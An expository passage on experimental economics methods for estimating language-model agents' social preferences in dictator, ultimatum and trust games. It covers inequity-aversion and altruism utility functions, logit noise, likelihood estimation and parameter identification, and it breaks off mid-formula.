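# Estimating the social preferences of language model agents when they play for themselves and for a principal

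## The three games and what it means to estimate a preference

In economics, a social preference is a concern for other people's payoffs that shows in a person's choices. Economists study these preferences with short games played for money, in which one player can give something up to help or punish another. Researchers now run the same games with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model becomes an agent when people let it not only answer their questions but also act for them, for instance by making offers or placing orders.

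Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, found that most of the models they tested favoured a nearly equal split of money, even where a selfish player would share nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that models differed widely. Some played almost selfishly, some played much like humans, and others offered more than half of the money.

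A generous move can have quite different motives in different games. We therefore have to start with the games to tell whether a language model's fair split of money shows a stable concern that can be given a number, and whether that number changes when the money belongs to a person the model represents.

### The dictator game

One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who makes no decisions. If the sum is $10 and the dictator gives $2, the dictator keeps $8. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing.

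People typically give about 20 percent, according to a 2003 survey by the economist Colin Camerer cited in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006). In that paper's own experiment, students in Russia, South Africa and the United States gave an average of 25 units out of 100.

In the dictator game, the recipient cannot retaliate or repay, so the dictator does not need to predict his reaction. Economists therefore treat the gift as their simplest measure of altruism or fairness. It is not a pure measure, because the gift also depends on what else the rules allow. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of many such experiments, and when Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined its data, they found that dictators give less if they can also take money from the recipient. These dictators presumably cared about strangers as much as anyone else did, but giving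 nothing no longer looked like the meanest choice.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. For example, if the responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10, the proposer keeps $6.

A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, since rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Human proposers, however, offered 40 percent on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers, across the 75 results from 37 papers that Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004) pooled in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*. Proposers offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. Responders often reject offers below 20 percent, according to the review of human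 evidence in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026).

A rejection is fairly easy to read, because the responder pays to deny the proposer a larger sum. The offer is harder. A proposer may offer $4 because she thinks it fair, or because she fears losing $10 over a stingy offer, and the money looks the same either way. Economists therefore compare offers with dictator gifts, where the fear has no place. If people give 20 percent as dictators and offer 40 percent as proposers, then very roughly half of the offer is insurance against rejection. (Very roughly, because the two averages come from different groups of people.)

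That subtraction does not work well for language models. Polachek and colleagues had ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, play both games, and only five offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators. For the other five, the subtraction would give a negative fear of rejection, which makes no sense as a motive. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish a game with a veto from a game without one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, came closest to the textbook case. It gave almost nothing as dictator, and as proposer its reasoning focused on how little it could offer without provoking a rejection.

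In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the recipient can refuse the gift, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. A selfish dictator therefore still gives nothing. But the prompt reads much like an ultimatum game, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, justified offering 40 percent by saying that offers of 40 to 50 percent are commonly accepted, even though the dictator gains nothing from acceptance in this game. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but the example shows how a habit from one game can be mistaken for generosity in another.

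### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced this game in 1995 as the investment game. In their version, both players start with $10. The first mover sends any part of her $10 to the second mover, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover returns as much as he likes. Suppose she sends $5. She has $5 left and he has $25. If he returns $7, they finish with $12 and $18, both better off than at the start.

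A purely selfish second mover returns nothing. A selfish first mover who foresees this sends nothing, and both stay at $10, although they would have $40 to share if she sent everything. But EconPort's handbook page on the original experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of 32 first movers sent money, an average of $5.16. First movers got back 50 cents less than they had sent, on average. Second movers were sharply divided. Of the 28 whose partner had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent.

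Later and larger samples gave similar results. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 people in six countries. First movers sent 60 percent of their money, and second movers returned 34 percent of what they had available. An earlier analysis that pooled 84 experiments found averages of 50 and 37 percent.

Sending money in this game can be an investment, a gift, or both. To separate these motives, Ashraf and colleagues had the same people play a dictator game in which the experimenters tripled the gift and the recipient could send nothing back. Students sent 45 units out of 100 in the trust game and still gave 24 in the dictator game. Ashraf and colleagues found that expected returns account for most of the differences between people in how much they send, with unconditional kindness playing a smaller part. Kovacs and colleagues found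 the opposite order, with dictator giving the strongest single correlate of sending, though it explained only 13 percent of the variation. Both teams agree that the amount sent does not measure trust alone, and their rankings may differ partly because they measured expectations differently. Ashraf and colleagues asked each first mover how much she expected back from the amount she had chosen to send, while Kovacs and colleagues asked everyone about the same fixed transfer of 5 units.

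How much language models send also depends on what the other player has done before. In *Social Priors* (2026), models trained towards prosocial answers sent about $8.6 out of $10 to a partner with a record of ten generous exchanges, and $4.3 after ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little. The partner's record is what changed, but someone who saw only the dollar figures might attribute the difference to kindness.

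### From average gifts to a fitted number

The simplest way to report any of these games is to average the gifts, but averages, though accurate, give little information. A model that always gives a quarter of the pot has the same average gift as a model that alternates between giving half and giving nothing, even though they play very differently. Cook and colleagues found that several models resemble the second, with answers that cluster near zero and near one half.

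Structural estimation goes a step further. The researcher writes down a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by the player's own payoff and the other player's, with a few unknown weights. She adds a rule for how scores turn into choices, allowing for some randomness, and then finds the weights that best explain the observed choices. This follows the economic idea of revealed preference, that an observer can infer what a person values from their consistent choices. It does not require the player to feel anything. Cook and colleagues say that language models do not want anything; the fitted weights summarise how their answers respond to payoffs.

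Collins gives an example of such a weight in *Distribution*, a textbook chapter. A responder in the ultimatum game loses 50 cents' worth of satisfaction for every dollar by which the other player is ahead. Economists write this weight as α, so here α = 0.5. If the proposer offers him $2.50 out of $10 and keeps $7.50, he loses $2.50 worth of satisfaction from the $5 gap, which exactly cancels the money he would receive. He therefore rejects any lower offer.

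The weight can predict his choices under payoffs he hasn't faced, assuming it stays the same when the payoffs change. If a proposal gives him $2 and the proposer $5, with the rest of the $10 going to neither, the $3 gap bothers him as much as losing $1.50. He should accept, since he still comes out 50 cents ahead. He would reject the same $2 if the proposer kept $8, because the $6 gap would bother him as much as losing $3. His average rejection rate in the ordinary game can't predict this difference. The assumption can fail, but a failed prediction is also useful because it shows that the weight described only his behavior in one game.

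In related work, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) tried to carry preferences from one game to another, using models as stand-ins for human subjects. They instructed models to care only about equity, only about efficiency or only about themselves, and observed their choices in simple dictator games. They then used the results to build new groups of agents. In more complicated two-stage games, these agents played more like people.

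A fitted weight also puts different experiments on one scale. A gift of $2 in Boston, an offer of 400 rupees in a simulated Indian village and a rejection in a third study are not directly comparable, but each can inform an estimate of how much a player dislikes a gap of one unit. Cook and colleagues used this scale to compare their models with human subjects, and concluded that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. The scale can also be used to compare one model under two prompts, but their results suggest that an estimate from one prompt may not hold under another. Changing the size of the pot hardly affected the splits, as one would hope if the preference were stable, but disguising the task, for example as a currency exchange, moved them towards self-interest.

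### How a model plays

The researcher sends the model a prompt describing the situation, and the model replies in text. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a typical trust-game prompt. The prompt defines the model's role and the rules, and requires an answer in a fixed, machine-readable format, with a brief line of reasoning and a whole number of dollars. A script extracts the number and records it as the move. Some researchers ask for the number alone. Polachek and colleagues did, and had to discard some replies that strayed too far from the instruction. Asking for reasons could change the move, so Cook and colleagues tested their dictator-game prompts with and without a request for reasons. The request shifted offers by no more than about six percentage points of the pot in any of ten models.

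One answer is not enough, because a model can reply differently to the same prompt. Raising a setting called temperature increases this variation by giving less likely words a better chance of being chosen. Horton and colleagues set the temperature to 1 in one of their experiments and collected 100 answers for each version of the prompt. Polachek and colleagues kept each model's default temperature and collected 150 answers per condition, for a total of 3,000 per model across two games, five stake sizes and two levels of starting wealth. Since the 150 answers come from a single model, they show how much that model's answers vary and should not be treated as a sample of 150 players.

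When a language model plays, the payment is always imaginary because the $10 exists only in the prompt. The other player is often imaginary too. Kovacs and colleagues paid their human participants for one game chosen at random, so a generous move could cost them money. These details matter even with people. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications of the trust game and found that the amount sent depends on whether payment is random and on whether the other player is simulated.

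### Playing for someone else

Suppose a woman asks a language-model agent to sell her old bicycle. She would accept as little as $100, and a buyer would pay as much as $200. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they divide the $100 of gain. At $150 they gain $50 each, while at $120 the buyer gains $80 and she gains $20.

The owner is the principal, the person for whom the model acts and who receives the payoff. The buyer is the counterparty, the player whom the model does not represent. If the owner sold the bicycle for $120 herself out of sympathy for a hard-up student, she would be choosing to give up some of her own money, but if her agent did the same, it would be giving up her money for a kindness she may never have wanted. So concern for the other side that looks admirable in a player with his own $10 may be a fault in a representative, and we cannot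 simply assume that a weight estimated in one role applies in the other.

Researchers can add this situation to any of the three games through delegation framing, which is prompt wording that says the model decides for a principal and not for itself. The payoffs can stay the same. Since the model receives nothing in either case, "for itself" is also a matter of wording, and what it can mean for a program is a separate question.

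A good agent does not necessarily maximize its principal's payoff. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports what people consider appropriate when a model plays the dictator or ultimatum game for someone. When the model divides the money or makes the opening offer, people think it should be neither ungenerous nor too generous. They do not object when it moves second and enforces fairness, even though in the ultimatum game that means rejecting an offer and forfeiting its principal's share.

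## Utility functions for altruism and inequity aversion

Before fitting a weight to a player's choices, a researcher has to decide what the weight multiplies, such as the other player's payoff or the gap between the two payoffs. Economists mostly use three formulas. These give the same predictions for many simple choices but different predictions for others, such as whether a player would ever pay to make someone else poorer.

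### Disliking a gap in either direction

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, yet accept very unequal outcomes when several of them compete for the same deal. They showed that one formula can account for both, as long as some people dislike inequality and others are selfish. For two players, the formula is

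U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The "max" turns a negative gap into zero, so only one of the two subtractions ever applies. A player who is behind loses α for every dollar of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, having $4 against the other's $6 is worth 4 − 1 = 3, and having $6 against $4 is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5.

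Both weights determine how much money a player will give up to narrow the gap. When a player who is ahead gives the other player $1, the gap shrinks by $2, so she is indifferent at β = 0.5. At β = 1 she would be willing to throw away $1 to reduce her lead by $1. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and kept β below 1, but they set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up $1 if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $3 at α = 0.5, $2 at α = 1 and $1.25 at α = 4.

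They also assumed that nobody minds being ahead more than they mind being behind (β ≤ α), and that nobody enjoys being ahead (β ≥ 0). They did not believe the second assumption, but argued that people who enjoy being ahead would hardly change the outcomes of the games they studied.

### What the formula predicts in the three games

Take a dictator with $10 who gives away g dollars, up to $5. She keeps 10 − g and leads by 10 − 2g, so

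U = 10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Only the last term depends on the gift. If β is above 1/2, each dollar she gives raises her utility until the payoffs are equal, and giving more would put her behind. If β is below 1/2, each dollar she gives lowers her utility. She therefore gives half or nothing, and no value of β makes a gift of $2 her single best choice.

Real people in the dictator game often give $2. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 20 percent gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between. To allow for such gifts, Fehr and Schmidt suggest making the utility loss from being ahead grow faster than the gap in payoffs. For example, if the loss were 0.05 times the square of the gap, a dictator with $10 to divide would do best by giving $2.50. Most researchers have kept the linear version.

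In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s below half gets s − α(1 − 2s), counting the whole pot as 1. Since rejecting is worth zero to him, he accepts if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The lowest share the responder will accept is 25 percent for α = 0.5, as in the previous section's example. It is 33 percent for α = 1 and 44 percent for α = 4, and it never reaches half. A responder offered more than half is ahead and always accepts, because β is less than 1. Rejections of low offers therefore provide information about α but not β.

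Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game doesn't show whether the responder is generous. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) added a moral motive to the utility function, a concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They found that a responder still rejects positive offers only if α, the weight on being behind, is above zero. They call α spite, because in a two-player game disliking being behind is mathematically the same as putting a negative weight on a richer player's payoff. Using estimates from an earlier experiment, they predicted that two types of people would reject low offers, one that would give nothing as dictators and one that would give a substantial share.

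A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half. If β is below 1/2, she wants to keep as much as she can, so she offers the lowest share she knows the responder will accept, or guesses if she doesn't know it. Suppose that 60 percent of responders would accept a quarter of the pot and 90 percent would accept a third. Offering a quarter earns a selfish proposer 0.6 × 75 = 45 percent of the pot on average, and offering a third earns her 0.9 × 67 = 60 percent. An offer of a third can therefore be consistent with β = 0.

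A player can also look selfish when he isn't. *Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2024), describes two responders who would each reject anything below 40 percent if they were alone, which implies α = 2. Suppose they compete for an offer of 3 percent, and one expects the other to accept. Rejecting can't prevent the proposer from keeping 97 percent, so that responder may as well take the 3 percent himself, even though his α is still 2.

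The trust game gives the second mover, or trustee, a choice much like the dictator's. In the previous section's example, the first mover's transfer of $5 left her with $5 and him with $25. If he returns b dollars, his utility is

U = 25 − b − β(20 − 2b) = 25 − 20β + (2β − 1)b

With β = 0.6, his utility is 13 if he returns nothing, 14.4 if he returns $7 and 15 if he returns $10, which leaves both with $15. With β = 0.4, the same three choices give him 17, 15.6 and 15. He therefore returns $10 in the first case and nothing in the second, but never $7.

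In this version of the game, the amount that equalises payoffs is always twice what the first mover sent. A trustee with β above 1/2 therefore returns more after a larger transfer, even though his utility function does not include the first mover's kindness. Researchers measuring reciprocity have to separate it from this effect.

### Weights on the other player's payoff

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences*, tested such theories on 467 participants, who made 1,697 decisions in 29 simple games. They wrote the utility function as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight that depends on who is ahead:

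U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy if x ≥ y

U = (1 − σ)x + σy if x < y

Here ρ is the weight on the other player's payoff when the player is ahead, and σ is the weight when the player is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is a special case of this one. When the player is ahead, x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy, so ρ = β. When the player is behind, x − α(y − x) equals (1 + α)x − αy, so σ = −α. Fehr and Schmidt allow only a σ of zero or less. Charness and Rabin also allow a positive σ, which means the player would give up some of their own payoff to help someone who is already ahead.

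Different values of the two weights describe quite different people, as Collins and Fehr and Charness show:

| Preference | ρ (when ahead) | σ (when behind) | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Ignores the other's payoff |
| Inequity averse | Positive | Negative | Pays to help a poorer player or to hurt a richer one |
| Altruistic | Positive | Positive | Pays to help either |
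| Spiteful | Negative | Negative | Pays to hurt either |
| Total payoff | 1/2 | 1/2 | Picks the largest sum |
| Worst-off player | 1 | 0 | Picks the option whose smaller payoff is largest |

Charness and Rabin also gave a reason why both weights might be positive. Suppose a player cares about the total payoff and about the payoff of whoever has least. When he is behind, his only reason to help the other player is to raise the total. When he is ahead, he also wants to help because the other player has least, so ρ is larger than σ. Their full model adds a reciprocity term that changes the weights when the other player has misbehaved.

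Fehr and Charness use α for the weight called σ here, so an inequity-averse person has a negative α in their review. Figures from that review appear below with the sign reversed to match Fehr and Schmidt's convention.

### Altruism with constant elasticity

Andreoni and Miller (2002) borrowed a formula that economists use for a shopper choosing between two goods. Here the goods are money for oneself and money for someone else. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) used it too. It is called the constant-elasticity, or CES, function:

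U = [a · x^r + (1 − a) · y^r]^(1/r)

The weight on self, a, lies between 0 and 1, and a player with a = 1 is purely selfish. The curvature, r, is at most 1 and determines how willing the player is to accept unequal payoffs for a larger total. At r = 1, the function is a weighted sum of the payoffs. As r approaches 0, it becomes x^a · y^(1 − a), and as r falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller payoff counts.

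Suppose a player with a = 0.5 divides 100 tokens, each worth $1 to her if she keeps it and $3 to the other player if she gives it away. With r = 1 she gives them all away, because that produces the largest total, $300. With r near 0 she gives away 50, so she gets $50 and the other player gets $150. With r far below zero she gives away 25, so that both get $75. If every token were worth $1 to either player, she would give away half with r near 0 or far below zero, and with r = 1 she wouldn't care how the tokens were split.

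An ordinary dictator game therefore can't reveal r. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) make a similar point in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, that giving money away and narrowing the gap are the same act when the sum is fixed. A player with a = 0.8 and r near 0 gives away 20 percent, and so does a player with a = 0.94 and r = −1. If each token given is worth $3 to the recipient, the first player still gives 20 tokens, but the second gives only about 13.

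The CES function can explain gifts between nothing and half. In the trust game above, a second mover with a = 0.8 and r near 0 returns $1, so the first mover ends up with a fifth of their joint $30. But the weight on the other player's payoff is never negative, so the function can't explain why anyone rejects a positive offer in the ultimatum game.

Chen, Liu and colleagues later fitted this function to GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They use α for the weight on self and ρ for the curvature, but these symbols have other meanings in the two formulas above.

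### One choice, three formulas

In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, a participant chose between 400 for each player and 375 for herself with 750 for the other player. The table shows the value of both options under each formula, using illustrative weights.

| Formula | Weights | 400 each | 375 for self, 750 for other | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | α = 0.5 | 400 | 187.5 | Equal |
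| Charness–Rabin | σ = 0.1 | 400 | 412.5 | Unequal |
| CES | a = 0.8, r near 0 | 400 | 430.8 | Unequal |
| CES | a = 0.8, r = −5 | 400 | 391.5 | Equal |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, nobody picks the unequal option, because it lowers the player's payoff by 25 and leaves her with less than the other player. Under Charness and Rabin's formula, she picks it if σ is above 1/15. The CES player with a = 0.8 picks it unless r is below about −3, which means she cares a great deal about equality.

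Fehr and Charness report that half of the participants picked the unequal option. In a similar task where helping was free, 69 percent chose 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. That choice is consistent with selfishness, because the participant gets 400 either way, but not with a positive α.

The same player, offered 20 percent of a pot in the ultimatum game, would reject it only if σ is below −1/3. No single σ can explain both this rejection and helping the richer player in the first task, which requires a σ above 0.07. She may well be responding consistently to how she is treated, since the proposer treated her badly in the second task and nobody did in the first. But in that case neither value of σ would describe her in general.

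### Human estimates of α and β

Fehr and Schmidt chose values for α and β by working backwards from published results on the ultimatum game. They assumed that α is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent. They assumed that β is 0 for 30 percent, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent. They then compared these values with results from other games, a test they called crude.

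With these values, 40 percent of dictators give half and the rest give nothing. The average gift is 20 percent of the pot, the same as the typical human average in the previous section. The distribution of gifts is different, because most dictators in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment gave something between nothing and half.

Critics disputed the motive as well as the numbers. Charness and Rabin concluded that their participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) reached a similar view after experiments with about 380 economics and business students. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) replied that people outside economics put substantially more weight on equality than economists do, which would explain some of the disagreement.

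Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to people's choices. They use α for being behind and β for being ahead, as we do here. The first version of their analysis was *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), and they have updated it as studies came in. Fehr and Charness report a later version with 297 estimates.

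| Human benchmark | α (behind) | β (ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Fehr and Schmidt's assumed values | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, December 2022 | 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) | 0.33 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40) |
| Later version, all tasks | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Later version, dictator experiments only | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Later version, strategic games only | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The average α was 0.43 in the first version and has risen with each update, though by less than the width of its interval. The assumed average α of 0.85 looks too high, while the assumed β was about right.

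The estimates behind these averages vary widely. In the December 2022 data, 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative, as were 21 of the 144 estimates of β. α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that α is never smaller than β. Most of the estimates are averages over a study's participants, so individuals vary even more. The average β also does not describe a typical dictator, since a person with β = 0.33 would give nothing.

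The estimates also depend on the kind of task. In strategic games, where both players' decisions affect the payoffs, the human estimate of α is 0.73, compared with 0.27 in dictator experiments, and the estimate of β is smaller. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in strategic games reflects reciprocity as well as the dislike of being behind. A responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the proposer as well as reducing inequality. So if a language model's α is estimated from its rejections of ultimatum offers, the human figure to compare it with is 0.73. If it were compared with 0.27, a model that rejected offers as often as people do would look unusually envious.

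The choice of participants is harder to settle. Nunnari and Pozzi found no clear difference between college students and other people, but 33 of their 42 studies used mostly students. Fehr and Charness looked at studies that sort people into types by offering them many choices between equal and unequal splits. In those studies, 29 to 58 percent of students were selfish, compared with 5 to 20 percent of people in broad population samples. Inequity-averse people made up 7 to 12 percent of students and 23 to 68 percent of the broader samples. A model may therefore appear fairer than students without being fairer than the general public.

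### Human estimates of altruism

For the CES function, Fehr and Charness report very large differences between individuals. People in the general population put more weight on others than students do and tend to have a negative r, which means they favor equality over a larger total. These differences remain after controlling for age.

Stanley and colleagues tried to measure altruism and inequity aversion at once. Their participants chose between two allocations, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5, so that helping the other player did not always narrow the gap. They compared 526 utility functions and chose one with seven parameters. Most participants put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. If the function had no other terms, this ratio would correspond to a = 0.9.

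They also found that people disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. Participants who had to predict other people's choices initially expected others to dislike being behind more.

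## From a model's answers to parameter values

Each formula in the previous section predicts a single best gift, except when gifts tie, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore add a random term to utility, which gives every possible gift some probability, and look for the weights that make the model's actual answers most probable.

### From utilities to probabilities

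Suppose a dictator can give away nothing, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a pot. If we measure payoffs as shares of the pot, Fehr and Schmidt's formula puts the utility of giving a share p at

U(p) = 1 − p − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)

The researcher assumes that each option's utility also gets a random boost or cut, which differs from one occasion to the next, and that the dictator picks the option with the highest total. The scale of this random part is λ, the choice noise. Economists usually draw it from the Gumbel distribution, because the probability of choosing p then takes a simple form called the logit:

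P(p) = exp(U(p)/λ) / [sum of exp(U(q)/λ) over all options q]

The table works this out for a dictator with α = 0.5, β = 0.6 and λ = 0.2.

| Share given | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| exp(U/λ) | 7.39 | 9.49 | 12.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Probability | 24.5% | 31.5% | 40.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Giving half has the highest utility, but she does it only 40 percent of the time, because giving a quarter or nothing is almost as good. At λ = 0.02 she would give half 92 percent of the time. With a very large λ she would choose all five options about equally often.

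Cook and colleagues use this model with gifts in steps of a tenth of the pot. Their version of the game lets the recipient refuse, so they also assume that the language model expects the recipient to accept any offer.

A researcher who fits a utility function without allowing for noise has to explain every odd answer as a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted utility functions to three language models' choices in games about shared costs and resources. The fits predicted new choices less well when they assumed that the models maximised utility almost perfectly than when they also estimated noise and limits on planning.

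### From probabilities to an estimate

If the model gives nothing in one answer and half in another, the dictator in the table would produce those two answers with probability 0.245 × 0.404, or about 0.10. This product is the likelihood of the answers. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one answer does not influence the next, so Abels and colleagues start each game in a fresh conversation.

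The product of many probabilities is tiny, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. Suppose a model answers 100 times, giving nothing 25 times, a quarter 31 times, half 40 times and three quarters 4 times. The log-likelihood under the parameters in the table is −120.8. For a selfish player, with α and β both zero, the highest possible log-likelihood is −145.6, at a λ of about 0.61. The answers are therefore tens of billions of times more probable under the parameters in the table than under the selfish ones.

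A computer can search for the values that maximize the likelihood, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. If the researcher holds λ at 0.2, the search gives β = 0.60 and α = 0.48.

She can measure how precise these estimates are with the bootstrap, as Cook and colleagues do. She draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers repeat and others are left out. She then refits the parameters and repeats the procedure, say, a thousand times. The standard deviation of each parameter's refitted values is its standard error. In this example, the usual large-sample approximation gives standard errors of about 0.05 for β and 0.2 for α. The estimate of α is much less precise because only four answers gave away more than half. Both standard errors reflect only the variation in one model's answers to one prompt.

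### Why ordinary dictator gifts cannot fix three parameters

The researcher in this example held λ at 0.2 because her data could not tell her what it was. To see why, compare the utility of each gift with that of an even split:

U(p) − U(1/2) = (2β − 1)(p − 1/2) if p is below 1/2

U(p) − U(1/2) = −(1 + 2α)(p − 1/2) if p is above 1/2

Logit probabilities depend only on differences in utility divided by λ. So every probability, and therefore the likelihood, depends on the parameters only through two quantities:

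(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

Two quantities cannot determine three unknowns. The quantities equal 1 and 10 for the dictator in the table and for each of the following players.

| λ | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |

All four players give each amount equally often, for example nothing 24.5 percent of the time and a quarter 31.5 percent of the time. But one of them doesn't mind being behind at all, and another minds it more than twice as much as the average person in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration. With a million answers, we could estimate the two quantities very precisely and still not tell these players apart. Economists say that the parameters are not identified.

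Every unit she gives away narrows the gap by exactly two, so her choices can't separate how she values her own payoff from how she values the gap. A larger pot doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same.

Estimation software may still print three numbers, but they depend on where the search started. If every bootstrap refit starts from the same place, the standard errors can look small. Cook and colleagues fitted all three parameters to gifts of this kind, which affects how we should read their estimates, covered in the next section. They report the parameters as logarithms, so all three must be positive, which rules out some combinations but leaves infinitely many.

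The data do show whether β is above 1/2, since λ is positive and so (2β − 1)/λ has the same sign as 2β − 1. If the model gives a quarter more often than nothing, and half more often than a quarter, the fitted β is above 1/2. In the example, requiring α ≥ 0 and β < 1 restricts β to between 0.55 and 1.

Abels and colleagues describe a different problem that affects all models of this kind. Doubling both the noise and every weight in the utility function leaves the choices unchanged. They solve this by making the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to one. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the player's own money already has a weight of one, which solves the same problem, so the information missing from the dictator game has to come from another source.

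### Changing the price of giving

The remedy is to make a gift worth more or less to the recipient than it costs the dictator. Suppose that each unit she gives away becomes m units for the recipient. If she gives p, she keeps 1 − p and the recipient gets mp. They are equal when p = 1/(1 + m), which is half the pot at m = 1 and a quarter at m = 3. As long as she is ahead,

U(p) = 1 − p − β(1 − p − mp) = (1 − β) + [β(1 + m) − 1]p

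Dividing by λ gives the slope that the data reveal:

slope = [β(1 + m) − 1]/λ

For a player with β = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the slope is (0.8 − 1)/0.1 = −2 at m = 1 and (1.6 − 1)/0.1 = +6 at m = 3. She tends to give nothing at m = 1 and to give until the payoffs are equal at m = 3. The next table compares her with two players whose choices at m = 1 look the same as hers as long as they are ahead.

| β | λ | Slope at m = 1 | Slope at m = 3 |
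|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 | +6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −2 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −2 | −1.5 |

A researcher can calculate β and λ from the observed slopes of −2 at m = 1 and +6 at m = 3. Going from m = 1 to m = 3 raises the slope by 2β/λ, so β/λ = 8/2 = 4. At m = 1 the slope is 2β/λ − 1/λ, so 1/λ = 8 + 2 = 10. Hence λ = 0.1 and β = 0.4. This assumes that λ is the same at both prices. The researcher could test that assumption by adding a third price, because the three slopes should lie on a straight line when plotted against m if λ is constant.

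When the dictator has given so much that she has less than the recipient, the slope is −[1 + α(1 + m)]/λ, which gives α once λ is known. A model may rarely give that much, which leaves little data for estimating α.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points in 25 decisions, with exchange rates between points and money drawn at random for each one. Abels and colleagues varied the returns so that equal play earned the model half as much as its partner, the same amount or twice as much. In some games they also gave one player a head start of up to 30 tokens, which changes the gap between the players' earnings without changing how much a player gives up by taking an action.

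If a model gives nothing in nearly every answer at one price, another hundred answers at that price add little information. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, recommend starting with a broad set of choices and then concentrating on those where the first estimates suggest the model is nearly indifferent. A player with β = 0.4 is indifferent at the price m = 1.5, where her gain from a narrower gap exactly offsets each unit she gives.

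### What ultimatum data add

Noise turns the ultimatum responder's sharp cutoff into a gradual one. For a share s below half,

P(accept) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s − α(1 − 2s))/λ)]

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, he accepts an offer of 10 percent about 5 percent of the time, an offer of 25 percent half the time and an offer of 40 percent about 95 percent of the time. The share he accepts half the time reveals α, and how quickly his acceptance rises around that share reveals λ. Estimating both therefore requires answers to several offers, including some that he accepts only some of the time.

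A researcher can estimate λ from the responder's answers and use it to find β from ordinary dictator gifts if the model is equally noisy in both roles. The researcher would have to defend this assumption, because the model answers yes or no as responder but chooses an amount as dictator.

For the proposer, the formula also has to include her beliefs about rejection. If q(s) is the probability she gives to his accepting a share s, then for offers up to half her expected utility is

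q(s) · [1 − s − β(1 − 2s)]

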